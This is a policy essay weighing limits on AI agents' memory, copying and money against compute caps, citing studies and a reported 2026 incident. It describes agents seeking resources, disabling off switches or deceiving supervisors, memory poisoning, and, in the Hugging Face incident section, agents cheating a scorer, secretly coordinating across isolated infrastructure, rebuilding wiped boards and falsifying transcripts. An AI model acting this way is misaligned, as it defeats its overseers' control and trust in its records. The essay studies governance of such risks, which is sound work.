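|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts and compute that a sponsor supplies | Closing the program or withdrawing its passwords |
| 2. Self-funding | Also holds money and earns enough to cover its costs | Shutting down the machine or account it runs on, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replicating | Also starts new instances and gives them its keys, policies and memory | Removing copies faster than it starts them |
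| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrites its own strategies, tools and code, and tests the changes | Countermeasures that keep working while it adapts to them |

At the first level, whoever pays for the agent can stop it in seconds. At the second, its owner may have lost interest or died, but the hosting company can still shut it down. At the third, a company that shuts down one instance leaves others running elsewhere with the same keys and instructions. Qu and colleagues conceded in April 2026 that nobody had yet built a fully self-sovereign agent. Agents still made too many errors over long jobs, and their attempts to improve themselves could make them worse at things they already did well. Partial versions existed, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot that managed a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet.

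An agent does not need superhuman intelligence to become hard to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that limited systems can be difficult to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. It describes a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between what AI systems can bring about at time t and people's means of governing them. Nobody can measure either quantity, but the formula helps show how the two kinds of rule differ. A compute cap is meant to slow the growth of C_AI, while limits on copies or money are mainly meant to stop C_control from falling behind, by keeping systems where people can still reach them.

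Memory lets an agent's faults outlast the session in which they arise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a poisoned attachment, acts on it and remembers it. Without memory, the attachment's influence would end with the session. An agent at the third level would also pass the fault on to every copy.

A single short run can also do grave harm that limits on memory, copying and money would not prevent. A model with no memory, no copies and no money might tell a terrorist how to make a virus more contagious. Or an operator might connect the model to the controls of a dam, and it might open the gates. Luuk calls the second kind of danger a "disaster waiting to happen", because the destructive machinery already exists and only a narrow authorisation protects it.

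Defenders can reply that although the deaths are permanent, the run that caused them is over, so people can investigate it, correct the model and guard the dam better. Self-funding copies, by contrast, can keep doing damage while the authorities look for them. Rules about access would also protect the dam, and they fit the spirit of the proposal because they don't limit the model's intelligence.

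The virus is a harder case, because only a capable model can give the dangerous answer, and the terrorist needs it only once. So the first premise holds for harms that continue because nobody can stop the system, but not for harms that one good answer makes possible. This is a large exception, because fear of engineered diseases is one reason people want capability limits.

### Competence without agency

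The second premise depends on an AI system being able to do its work very well without being very independent. Boddy and Joseph (2025) defend a version of this idea in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*. (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots.) They treat agency as separate from intelligence and divide it into three dimensions. *Preference rigidity* is how firmly a system holds the same preferences across tasks, *independent operation* is how far it gets without asking for instructions, and *goal persistence* is how hard it keeps trying when something blocks it.

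Two agents that book travel could be equally good at finding flights and still differ in rigidity, independence and persistence. A rigid agent picks the same airline for every trip, an independent one works out the likely date instead of asking, and a persistent one tries four more websites after the first rejects the card. Boddy and Joseph complain that most tests of agents hide these differences because they record whether the agent finished the job, which depends on both skill and agency.

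Boddy and Joseph want to measure agency inside the model, where an agent would find it harder to fake. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate some property of what the model is doing. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes to read a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social status, and built a dashboard on which users could change those assumptions. Boddy and Joseph would similarly train probes for the dimensions of agency and give operators sliders to adjust them.

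To move a slider, the software replaces a layer's numbers h with h + αv, where v is the direction in which the numbers shift when, for example, the model acts more independently, and α is the size of the push. A second probe reads the result, and a controller adjusts α until the reading reaches the operator's target, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1. An operator could turn down independence on an agent that runs a power station but keep persistence high so that the agent stays reliable. Regulators could test agents before release, set different limits for different industries and cap agency at a fixed level. Insurers could charge more for agents with high readings.

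Boddy and Joseph have not tested the sliders. The decisive experiment would be to turn persistence down and check whether the model still solved problems as well as before. It might not, since solving hard problems often takes persistence after the first attempt fails. The sliders also don't limit memory, copies or money. Persistence and memory can occur separately, as in a model that pursues a goal stubbornly for ten minutes but retains nothing afterwards, or an archive that stores everything but has no goals. Limits on memory, copies and money are in one respect easier to separate from intelligence than limits on agency are, because a company can withhold a database, a payment account or permission to start copies without changing the model's weights.

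*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposed a more radical separation. Its "Scientist AI", as Boddy and Joseph summarise it, would explain the world from observations but would never act to please people or pursue ideals. It could help with research and protect people against misaligned agents. Aguirre, who wants caps on compute, also leaves room in *Keep the Future Human* for smart, general "oracles" that stay passive. If developers can build such systems, great intelligence does not require much agency. But keeping them passive would take further rules, because an engineer could make an agent by combining an oracle with a program, repeatedly asking the oracle for the next step towards some goal, having the program carry it out and reporting the result.

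The main difficulty with the second premise is that memory is often part of ability. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that an agent may store the results of a long computation for later use, or retrain itself to do in one step what used to take a long search. For an agent that learns continually, erasing what it has learned also erases skill. Limits on copying can reduce ability too, since some of the non-model gains that weaken compute caps come from copies dividing up the work.

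The most defensible claim is that these limits need not lower competence much on tasks with a clear end. A translator can do a good job on today's letter without remembering last month's, and a memory rule can let a system keep notes until it finishes a task. But for a research project that lasts two years, a strict memory limit would in effect be a capability limit, and the government would have to justify it as one.

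### Why capable agents seek resources

Another argument for these limits is that competent agents will tend to seek what the limits would deny them, because the same resources can serve very different goals. An agent trying to cure a disease and an agent trying to sell shoes would both do better with more money, more compute and more time before anyone switched them off. *How to Count AIs* notes that extra compute lets an agent run larger swarms, reason for longer and remember more. Legal rights are also a resource, because they can permit actions that help an agent achieve its goals. The argument does not assume that agents fear death or want things the way people do.

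Osogami goes further, writing that seizing control of its surroundings is often an agent's optimal strategy, and that an agent whose goals differ from people's could disable its off switch or deceive its supervisors. But a strategy that is optimal in theory may not be worthwhile for a particular job. Suppose an agent can spend one hour obtaining compute that doubles its speed. A job that would have taken T hours now takes 1 + T/2 hours, which saves time only if T is greater than two. An agent that only has to translate a letter therefore has no reason to obtain more compute. The argument is much stronger for agents with open-ended goals and long plans, especially if nobody is likely to catch them.

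This is a good reason to limit how long agents act alone, as Osogami proposes. He would let agents take up to T actions in a row before having to consult a person, once there was enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. Developers would file a list of permitted actions, the maximum sequence length and their safety evidence, and a regulator would decide whether to allow the agent. The limit might apply only to actions with effects outside the system, such as sending an email, and not to the agent's private reasoning.

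The evidence would always be limited, because an agent with ten possible actions can combine them into 10²⁰ sequences of 20 actions, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of these. Osogami also admits that he has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance.

*How to Count AIs* presents agents' need for resources as a means of controlling them. An agent cannot run without compute, so whoever controls its supply can reward, restrain or end it. This works best while the agent depends on a legally accountable supplier. An agent with savings and several hosts can bypass any one supplier. A limit on accumulation therefore has to apply before the agent has accumulated much, and it should bind the agent's suppliers, since the agent itself may have reasons to evade it.

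### Data stores, hosts and payments

An agent needs a data store for its memory and a machine to run each copy, and its money usually moves through a payment service, so inspectors have places to look. A self-funding agent at the second level still depends on one host or on an account that requires an identity check. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring unusual patterns of automated server rental, making fully automated participation in markets more costly, and checking for a human at sensitive points. Luuk would also require approval from several people, or a physical key, before an agent could take a critical action.

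Luuk tried to show by simulation how much such gates would help. In his model, agents test ideas one after another, and a fraction r of the ideas are useful. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it deliberately picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a useful idea is therefore β + (1 − β)r. If r is 0.1, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and one with β = 0.1 only 19 per cent, so the first finds useful ideas 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, this ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or nine.

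Luuk then added gates, which are steps that needed authorisation. In a digital setting, they cut the more intelligent agent's lead from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, and he concluded that gates slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. Much of this effect is simple arithmetic. If two agents need 86 hours and 10 hours for a job, the ratio is 8.6. With a 32-hour wait added to both, they need 118 and 42 hours, a ratio of 2.8. The faster agent loses more of its relative lead, but it still finishes 76 hours earlier. Agents in the simulation also cannot break through a gate. The results are therefore evidence about the effect of a secure gate, but not about whether engineers can build one that a superintelligent agent could not bypass.

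Inspection also reduces privacy. An assistant's stored memories may include someone's diary, medical questions and letters to a lawyer, and payment records can reveal nearly as much. Someone who has a model's weights and suitable machines can give the model a memory and run copies at home without telling anyone. Qu and colleagues note that cryptocurrency wallets need no verified identity and that some suppliers of models and servers already accept cryptocurrency. They conclude that central control affects how common self-sovereign agents become but cannot prevent them entirely. Even a few might cause trouble, as a few early malware programs did.

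The privacy problem can be partly solved. An inspector can count how many instances a customer runs without reading what they write, and an auditor can check that a company deletes memories on time without opening each one. Private use is harder to deal with, but a home computer can run far fewer copies than a data centre, so a rule that covers only large hosts would still catch large fleets, though it will become less effective as hardware improves. The tools for inspecting memory also need work. *Always-On Agents* reports that only about a third of the literature it had collected dealt with governing what agents store, even after fifteen rounds of searches aimed at governance and related fields.

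A compute cap is in one respect easier to enforce than limits on memory and copies, because inspectors need to watch only a few large training sites, whereas copies of a finished model can run on machines all over the world. The third premise is true of agents that run on commercial services, but it does not give those limits a clear advantage over caps.

### What the limits would cost people

The fourth premise is plausible at first sight. Unlike a compute cap, a limit on copies lets the model exist, so a doctor or student can still ask it a question. Limits on copying are also easier to justify than limits on research.

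But the burden depends heavily on how legislators write the rule. A ban on keeping personal information after a session would deprive a man with dementia of the assistant that reminds him who his visitors are. Requiring a permit for every hundredth instance could leave patients waiting while a hospital applied for one. By contrast, a rule that no agent may hold money unless a named person is responsible for it would not burden most people. A compute cap so high that only two companies would reach it in the next five years might burden fewer people than a carelessly written law on memory.

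In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina, a lawyer who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues that a ban on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work) is useless if it prohibits "whatever could lead to extinction", because no court could apply it until too late. Nuclear agreements use concrete thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and she thinks AI needs similar ones. She mentions autonomous replication and scalable resource acquisition as examples. If nobody defines such thresholds, she expects policymakers to fall back on compute caps because compute is the easiest thing to measure.

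Katalina's examples show how much the wording matters. A law against systems that *can* replicate themselves is a capability limit, and it would forbid a model that its owner keeps on one locked machine. A law against letting a system replicate without permission doesn't limit the model's abilities, so only this law fits the proposal here. Nobody has worked out a numerical limit for it comparable to 8 kilograms of plutonium.

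Limits on replication and accumulation would probably burden people less than a cap on capability if they covered only copies that AI agents start themselves and money that no person is responsible for, because few people depend on either today. This argument is much weaker for a broad limit on memory, since memory is a large part of what makes an assistant useful.

### Regulating what AI does to people

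A rival proposal would regulate an AI system's conduct directly. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) argues that civilian AI systems should respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference. These include the rights to life, property and freedom from torture. Positive rights entitle people to something, such as education or health care. The state is the natural body to provide those, and it would be odd to expect every AI system to do so. Bajgar and Horenovsky also expect countries to agree on negative rights more easily, since even authoritarian governments do not want dangerous machines in their streets.

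An international convention would list the protected rights, and national courts, perhaps with a specialised international agency, would apply them. An action would comply with human rights if this system would judge that it did. Most cases would never reach a court. AI systems would learn to predict the rulings, partly from past judgments, and would reject plans that carried too much risk of being ruled a violation. For example, a cleaning robot could aim for a spotless house, but it could not keep the inhabitants out to achieve this.

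To make an AI system respect human rights, Bajgar and Horenovsky would subtract a penalty from its reward when it violated them. They suggest a penalty of R_max/p, where R_max is the greatest reward the system can earn and p is the probability with which it should respect the right. The formula cannot be right as stated, because with p = 0.99 the penalty would barely exceed the greatest reward, and only plans more than 99 per cent likely to violate the right would have a negative expected value. The formula works if p is instead the probability of violation that people will tolerate. If they tolerate one in a thousand, the penalty is a thousand times the greatest reward, and any riskier plan has a negative expected value.

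This proposal covers some cases that limits on memory and copies miss. It would forbid an AI from helping to kill people even in a single short run, and it would allow a thousand copies to do someone's accounts. It is probably the least restrictive of the proposals for lawful users.

The weakness of conduct rules is that someone has to recognise the violation. If the AI system does so, people have to trust its judgment, and Bajgar and Horenovsky admit that a clever system would have an incentive to manipulate the officials who judge it, which they call one of the main open challenges. If a court recognises the violation afterwards, it can order a remedy only against a person it can identify or a system it can stop. It would have neither if the culprit were a self-funding agent with copies in twelve countries. Accumulation can also be dangerous before it violates anyone's rights. An agent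 that lawfully buys up half the server capacity in a region may infringe no negative right at any step, but it becomes much harder to control. Conduct rules therefore work better when other rules keep the system within reach of a court.

### Replacement or complement

Luuk comes closest to arguing that such limits should replace limits on intelligence. He thinks intelligence achieves little without knowledge and control. Archimedes could not have discovered relativity because he lacked the measurements and mathematics of later centuries. A superintelligent system would likewise have to wait for experiments. In Luuk's simulation, an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time in a physical setting, where each test was slow, and 9.4 in a digital one.

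Luuk then poses a dilemma for anyone who would rather limit intelligence. If AI improves very fast, no operator can reduce a running system's intelligence in time. If it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge have time to work. But the first half of the dilemma does not apply to a compute cap, which takes effect before anyone trains the model. Luuk accepts that gates also have to be in place beforehand. He also acknowledges that lower intelligence substantially delayed progress in every scenario he simulated, and that purely digital systems can escape the slow pace of physical experiments. Copying and earning money online are easiest for such systems.

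Capability also affects how well the other limits hold. A weak agent cannot find a flaw in a bank's checks or earn enough to pay for its servers. A fully self-sovereign agent, by definition, adapts to the measures people take against it. The more capable agents become, the less a government can rely on permits and account rules alone. Osogami, who also wants to regulate what agents do, still includes training compute in a wider set of rules.

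The four premises therefore support limits on memory, copying and money as a complement to capability limits, and sometimes as the first measure to try. A state that fears large numbers of self-funding agents should see whether copying permits and rules on accounts are enough to control them before it caps compute. These limits would do little for a state that fears a single answer about a virus could help someone cause harm. That state has to restrict the dangerous knowledge or the model that can work it out.

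## Memory: what a system may keep and carry forward

A law that limits AI memory has to specify which memory it covers, because an AI system can carry information forward in four ways. Its weights hold information from training, including some facts about real people. Its *context window* holds the text it is working on, such as the user's question and the documents it has opened. The software around the model can save notes and copy the relevant ones into the context window in a later session. Many instances of the system can also read and write one shared store, so that each can use information the others have recorded.

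| Kind of memory | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model that can recite a private address from its training data | Retraining the model or withdrawing it |
| Working text | The letter that a translation agent is translating | The end of the run, if nobody saves the text |
| Stored record | A note that a user is allergic to penicillin | Deleting the note, its copies and any summary based on it |
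| Shared store | A list of failed repairs that fifty maintenance agents consult | Deleting the list and closing the channel, since an instance could post it again |

*Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (2025) describes agents that discard their working text when a task ends and others that condense it into a long-term archive. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, points out in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that the model is not retrained when such an agent "learns" from its users. Most of what an assistant remembers about its user is therefore in stored notes, which are much easier to delete than anything in the weights.

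### Memory about people and memory of an aim

Suppose an agent manages a bookshop and stores two notes. The first threatens a customer's privacy because it records that she buys books about grief. The second is an instruction to keep cutting prices until the shop has half the local market. Privacy law does not apply to the second note because it contains no personal data, but the note would let a new instance resume the price war after the owner thought it was over.

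Remembering an aim is usually useful. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, explains that agents often choose actions that look good in the moment and lose sight of the overall objective. A lasting record of the goal counters this, and a shared record can turn separate agents into a coordinated team. The same records would also help agents pursue an aim that nobody wants.

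Memory can also pull an agent away from its instructions. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this *goal drift*, a gradual shift caused by biases that build up in what the agent stores. A ban on storing goals would thus remove a protection along with a danger. The danger of stubborn long-term plans is also limited for now, because agents still tend to lack consistent commitments across long sessions, according to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026).

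### Storage limitation and the right to erasure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to what a system remembers about people. Under its principle of *storage limitation*, an organisation may keep data that identify someone only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period. A hotel's booking agent may need a record of a guest's diet until she checks out, or longer if she has asked the hotel to remember it, but the hotel may not keep it for a decade in case it proves useful. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, takes the same view of agents that store data "just in case" or to improve performance.

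The *right to erasure* lets a person have her data deleted on certain grounds, for example because the organisation no longer needs the data or because she has withdrawn the consent it relied on. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health and legal claims.

The right to erasure clearly applies to stored records. The practical difficulty is finding every copy, backup and summary. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the national data protection authorities, reported in February 2026 that several challenges still hindered full implementation of the right.

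Information is much harder to delete from a model's weights. Each weight contributes to many outputs, so an engineer cannot simply find the ones that hold a woman's address and delete them. The company could remove the address from the training data and train the model again, at great expense. It could try *machine unlearning*, which adjusts the weights to suppress particular information, but it could not be sure that the information was gone. A filter on the model's output would hide the address but leave it in the weights.

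The law on model weights is also unsettled. In its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a trained model isn't always anonymous. Authorities must judge each model by how likely someone is to extract personal data from it, using means they could reasonably be expected to use. This test helps authorities decide whether the GDPR applies to a model, but it doesn't cover how a developer should remove one person's data from it.

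Preventing memorisation is more practical. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* explains that, under draft guidelines the EDPB adopted in July 2026, developers who take measures against memorisation have a better chance of justifying their use of scraped data. The equivalent for assistants would be to keep private conversations out of training unless the user separately agrees. Deleting the stored notes would then be close to a complete remedy.

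### How stored memory changes an agent's behaviour

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested whether ordinary use makes an agent less safe even if nobody attacks it. They ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Mistakes increased both with memory and without it because the messages became more sensitive, so the increase alone did not show that use had made the agent less safe.

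The researchers copied the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 requests. They attributed a failure to memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. If Uᵢ is 1 when request i produces such a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure rate after ℓ interactions is q(ℓ) = (U₁ + U₂ + … + U₄₀) / 40.

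The team compared eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar's office and Enron mailboxes. In the two simulations, each with about 4,000 interactions, designs that searched widely through old records reached rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, or 12 to 20 of the 40 requests. A design that favoured recent material stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. The rise mostly persisted when the team shuffled the interactions, so the amount stored probably matters more than the order.

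These rates don't predict how often agents fail in daily use, because the researchers ran a stress test with requests on which at least one design had already failed. Randomly chosen requests showed the same rise, but at lower rates. An AI judge decided which replies were unsafe, and it agreed with human reviewers in about 91 per cent of 855 checks.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work inside a user's computer. The researchers filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless conversation between developers, then gave them 20 software tasks. More memory made the agents more likely to expose secret login details in all seven combinations of model and platform. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 2 tasks in 20 on one platform and 6 in 20 on the other, and no agent flagged the problem. Because there were so few tasks, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its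 size.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) tests agents with a mix of accurate and misleading memories over several rounds, across 7 domains and 36 types of risk. The agents' safety fell substantially as biased memories built up, and fixed warnings in their instructions were not enough to prevent the decline.

These are good reasons to control what agents store and retrieve. But the experiments measured leaks, errors and carelessness, and did not test whether memory makes an agent pursue a forbidden aim for longer. They therefore offer little support for a general ban on memory as a way to stop runaway agents.

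### Four rules under the proportionality test

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls on how agents write, keep, retrieve and delete memory. This matters for the necessity test, because a government that can restrict one of these steps may not need to ban memory altogether.

**Single-session operation.** A single-session rule would make a system discard everything except its weights when a session ends. The law would have to define a session, or a company could keep one open for a year. The best argument for the rule is that a company whose assistant has listened to someone for years may be able to predict and influence them far better than they can predict the assistant. Preventing this is a legitimate aim, but shorter storage and deletion on request would serve it with less burden on people who want an assistant to remember them. Because memory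 also contributes to a system's capability, a general single-session rule would probably fail the necessity test. It would be easier to justify for a domestic abuse helpline, whose callers may be in danger if anyone finds a record. Other users could have a right to a session that leaves no memory.

**Expiry dates.** The flat results for recent memory support some kind of expiry. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) found that few agents had any form of memory ageing. But an expiry date alone may not limit how much an agent stores. With a 90-day limit, an assistant used five times a day would accumulate 450 interactions, while an office agent handling 200 requests a day would accumulate 18,000, more than four times as many as either simulation contained. Busy agents would therefore also need a limit on how much they retrieve.

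Summaries could also keep information past its expiry date. A note from 1 March would expire on 30 May, but if the agent summarised it on 20 May and the clock restarted, the information would last until 18 August. The law should make a summary expire with its oldest source. With that correction, an expiry rule is clear, and users could adjust its burden by renewing notes they still want. A stored aim could expire in the same way unless a named person renewed it, which would take the owner of a legitimate agent a moment each month.

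The easiest rule to justify is that users should be able to read and delete a system's memory, because it gives them more control and puts most of the burden on companies. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* reports that the AEPD expects memory to support access, correction and erasure. Some agents keep their notes in ordinary text files that users can open. Summaries are harder to correct or erase. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an agent that reads about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees, stores the range as typical for European staff, and tells a third employee to expect £20,000. Deleting one of the original emails would leave the range in place. Developers therefore need to record the sources of each summary, especially since planted false information can also spread and be hard to remove, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*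 (2026) warns.

User control does little about dangerous aims. Someone who wants an agent to continue a harmful project has no reason to delete its notes.

Companies can separate the memories of different users and purposes, which protects privacy, and they can stop instances from sharing a memory store, which makes unwanted coordination harder. Both measures have drawbacks. The survey on memory security describes an evaluation in which limiting recall reduced leaks but also made the agent withhold information it was allowed to share. In a hospital, such a limit could lead an agent to leave out a patient's allergy.

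A state would also have to consider a milder alternative, a monitor that checks retrieved notes before the agent replies and can remove a note or refer the request for verification. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that caught 97 per cent of memory failures in the medical simulation and 98.4 per cent in the registrar's office. Its combined accuracy scores imply that roughly half of its warnings in the medical simulation, and six in ten in the registrar's office, were false. This performance may be acceptable for an office assistant, but not for agents that could do serious damage if the monitor missed one exchange. A proportionate law would separate memories by default, permit sharing through approved and recorded channels, and reserve strict isolation for dangerous work.

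### A care assistant that remembers for ten years

Suppose Marta learns at 70 that she has Parkinson's disease. Over the next ten years, an AI assistant reminds her to take her medicine, records her falls and keeps a note of which of her children to call. It would be nearly useless if it had to forget everything after each session. A 90-day limit on all stored data would erase the records of her penicillin allergy and of the slow decline that her neurologist wants to see.

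Keeping everything would be dangerous too. In one failure that Al-Tawaha and colleagues found, an agent used an old address from memory although the current email thread corrected it. The same error with a dose could put Marta in hospital. It would be better to set expiry by purpose, as the GDPR's storage limitation principle already requires. Her allergy could stay on file with a yearly check by a clinician, a dose could expire when her prescription changes, and small talk could be deleted after a month. The GDPR also requires a special justification, such as explicit consent, for using health data.

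The company should keep Marta's record separate from its other customers' records. In the medical simulation, which had 13 overlapping patient histories, failures rose fastest in a design that both searched widely and summarised heavily. An assistant with one patient has fewer people to mix up, so its risk is probably lower, although this is an inference from an office simulation, not a result from testing care assistants.

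If Marta develops dementia, she will find it harder to use her right to read and delete the record. Her son could use it for her, but the record may contain her complaints about him. While she is well, she should be able to choose who may read which parts, and an independent advocate should be responsible for any parts she has not assigned. The assistant's stored aims need similar care. If she decides to stop taking a drug, the assistant must not keep an old instruction to make her take it.

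In Marta's case, allowing long memory passes the proportionality test more easily than banning it would. Narrow rules on purpose, access and separation protect her and still let the assistant do its job.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a harder case, because the relevant memory did not belong to any single agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model operating under reduced safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the most detailed independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research wrote it. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details.

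OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended to isolate them from one another. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to cheat, found traces of other agents on shared infrastructure and set up a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

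The board let work outlast the agent that began it. About ten hours after the main board appeared, a new agent with the same task and a larger budget asked the board's founder for its notes. The founder posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent later directed hundreds of others, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. When a technical reset returned an agent to an earlier state, its messages to the others remained. After the period METR investigated, other agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method for signing messages that the first group had developed.

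Deleting the shared memory did not solve the problem. After finding agents misusing the same infrastructure, OpenAI switched to a fresh system on 6 July, which erased the agents' earlier messages. The first new runs in METR's records began on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours agents had rebuilt a message board without the old messages and were communicating again. Researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May. If that tendency was in the models' weights, deleting the messages would not have removed it.

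METR concluded that the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. It was less sure how much coordination helped overall, because the agents never found a general way to cheat the scorer during the period studied. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and it found mistakes in their work. Still, the handover of notes is direct evidence that an aim can pass from one instance to another through a shared store.

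A ban on memory between sessions would not have addressed the problem, because the agents were working on single long tasks and stored their shared notes externally. A 30-day expiry date would have been far too slow, and rules about personal data would not have covered most of the planning. Separation addresses this danger best, and it would easily pass the proportionality test here because isolating test agents deprives hardly anyone of a useful service.

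But OpenAI already meant to separate these agents, so a law that only repeated this intention would have changed nothing. An effective law would have to require companies to test the barriers, watch for unexpected communication and stop the runs when they find it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists confined execution, regular security testing and more monitoring among the company's planned remedies.

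### Deleting data and keeping evidence

During the attack, agents obtained private database records and private repositories from Hugging Face and shared them on the board. The owners of that material have good reason to want it erased, but they may also need the board as evidence of who took it, because the right to an effective remedy is hard to exercise without proof.

Engineers who want accountable agents often favour keeping everything. *Springdrift* (2026) proposes an *append-only* memory, where the software can add entries but never remove them, so that investigators can reconstruct past decisions. If those entries contain personal data, the design conflicts with the right to erasure. The AEPD's guidance contains the same tension, since its measures include both traceability and a policy of selectively not logging. Inside Privacy notes that rights of access and erasure can extend to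 logs.

The GDPR resolves part of the conflict. An organisation may refuse erasure where it needs the data for a legal claim, and a person can ask it to keep data she needs for her own claim while restricting other uses. But these provisions help only if the data still exist when she discovers the harm. If an agent leaks a tenant's medical letter to a landlord in March and she finds out in November, a log deleted after 90 days can't support her claim.

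The best solution is to separate the agent's memory from the evidence log. When Marta deletes a note, her assistant should lose access to it at once. A sealed log that the assistant cannot read could keep a record for a year or two of which instance wrote the note, when that instance used it and who deleted it. The log could keep the note's content for a much shorter time, unless an incident or a complaint requires it to be preserved. If Marta's son deleted a note about a fall to hide neglect, the log would at least show that he deleted it.

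Even a log without content can reveal private facts, such as nightly calls to a crisis line. The log therefore needs its own proportionality test, and it should have few fields, a fixed end date and a stated purpose. Ordinary conversations need less logging than payments or changes to medical instructions. Inspectors also need rules on when they may open the log, and those rules belong with the powers of an oversight body.

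The Hugging Face incident shows what investigators lose without such a log. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main board made on 20 July. It saw only one transcript from before the wipe of 6 July, and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. Resets had removed small parts of many later transcripts. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's data expressed interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions, all apparently from small tests.

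A company should therefore copy a shared store before wiping it, and keep both the copy and its logs where agents cannot change them. The law could require this as soon as a company suspects a serious incident. The company should keep any stolen personal data in the copy sealed, and delete it once the investigation and any legal claims have ended.

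## Replication: how many copies may run, and who may start them

Wiping an agent's memory achieves little if other copies are still running with the same notes. A limit on copying would help, but "copying" can mean four different acts, and a law that treats them alike will restrict the wrong people.

| Act | Example | What a law could regulate |
|---|---|---|
| People publish or steal weights | A company posts a model's files for anyone to download | The release, or the security of the files |
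| An operator starts more instances | A shop runs 300 copies of its help-desk agent in December instead of 50 | The operator's records and its ability to stop every copy |
| An agent starts instances without permission | An agent that should be tidying a database puts a copy of itself on a rented server | The agent's access, and the company that rents out the server |
| A system builds its successor | A model designs and trains a more capable model | The research and the training run |

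A replication rule should mainly cover instances that an agent starts without permission, because then the number of copies can grow without any person deciding that it should. An operator who starts more instances is usually serving more customers, and a general cap would ration the service. Very large fleets still need some attention, even when an operator starts them. OpenAI itself was running the tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so a rule about self-copying would not have prevented the attack. Operators could also be required to know how many instances they are running and to be able to stop them all, which would burden ordinary businesses very little.

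Stealing model weights is already a crime in most places, so a more useful law would require companies to guard the files. A successor model has new weights and perhaps new aims, so it doesn't count as a copy and is better governed by rules about research, such as the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes.

The law would have to define "permission" carefully, because agents already start helpers routinely. *How to Count AIs* mentions Kimi K2.5, a model whose maker says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one complex task. Such a system would be impractical if a person had to approve each helper. Qu and colleagues distinguish scaling from reproduction, in which each new instance runs independently and can earn money, adapt and reproduce in turn. An operator could therefore give standing permission for helpers that run on the operator's account, end with the task and cannot start further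 instances. A copy that can outlive the task or make more copies would need specific approval from a named person.

### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, AI scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines for AI development. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This red line covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement does not bind any government, but it is the best-known attempt to limit replication.

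As a draft for a law, it has two problems. It puts copying and building successors under one rule, although they need different controls. It also bans systems that are *able* to copy themselves, which makes it a capability limit, and a broad one, because ordinary software work involves copying files and starting programs. A state should first check whether it is enough to ban unapproved copying and deny agents the access they would need to do it.

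There is a good argument for the stricter wording. A rule about conduct protects people only while somebody can contain the agent, because an agent that has escaped its operator will not seek permission to copy itself. Tests of ability therefore matter even if the law regulates only conduct, since regulators can use them to judge how strong the containment has to be.

### What tests have found

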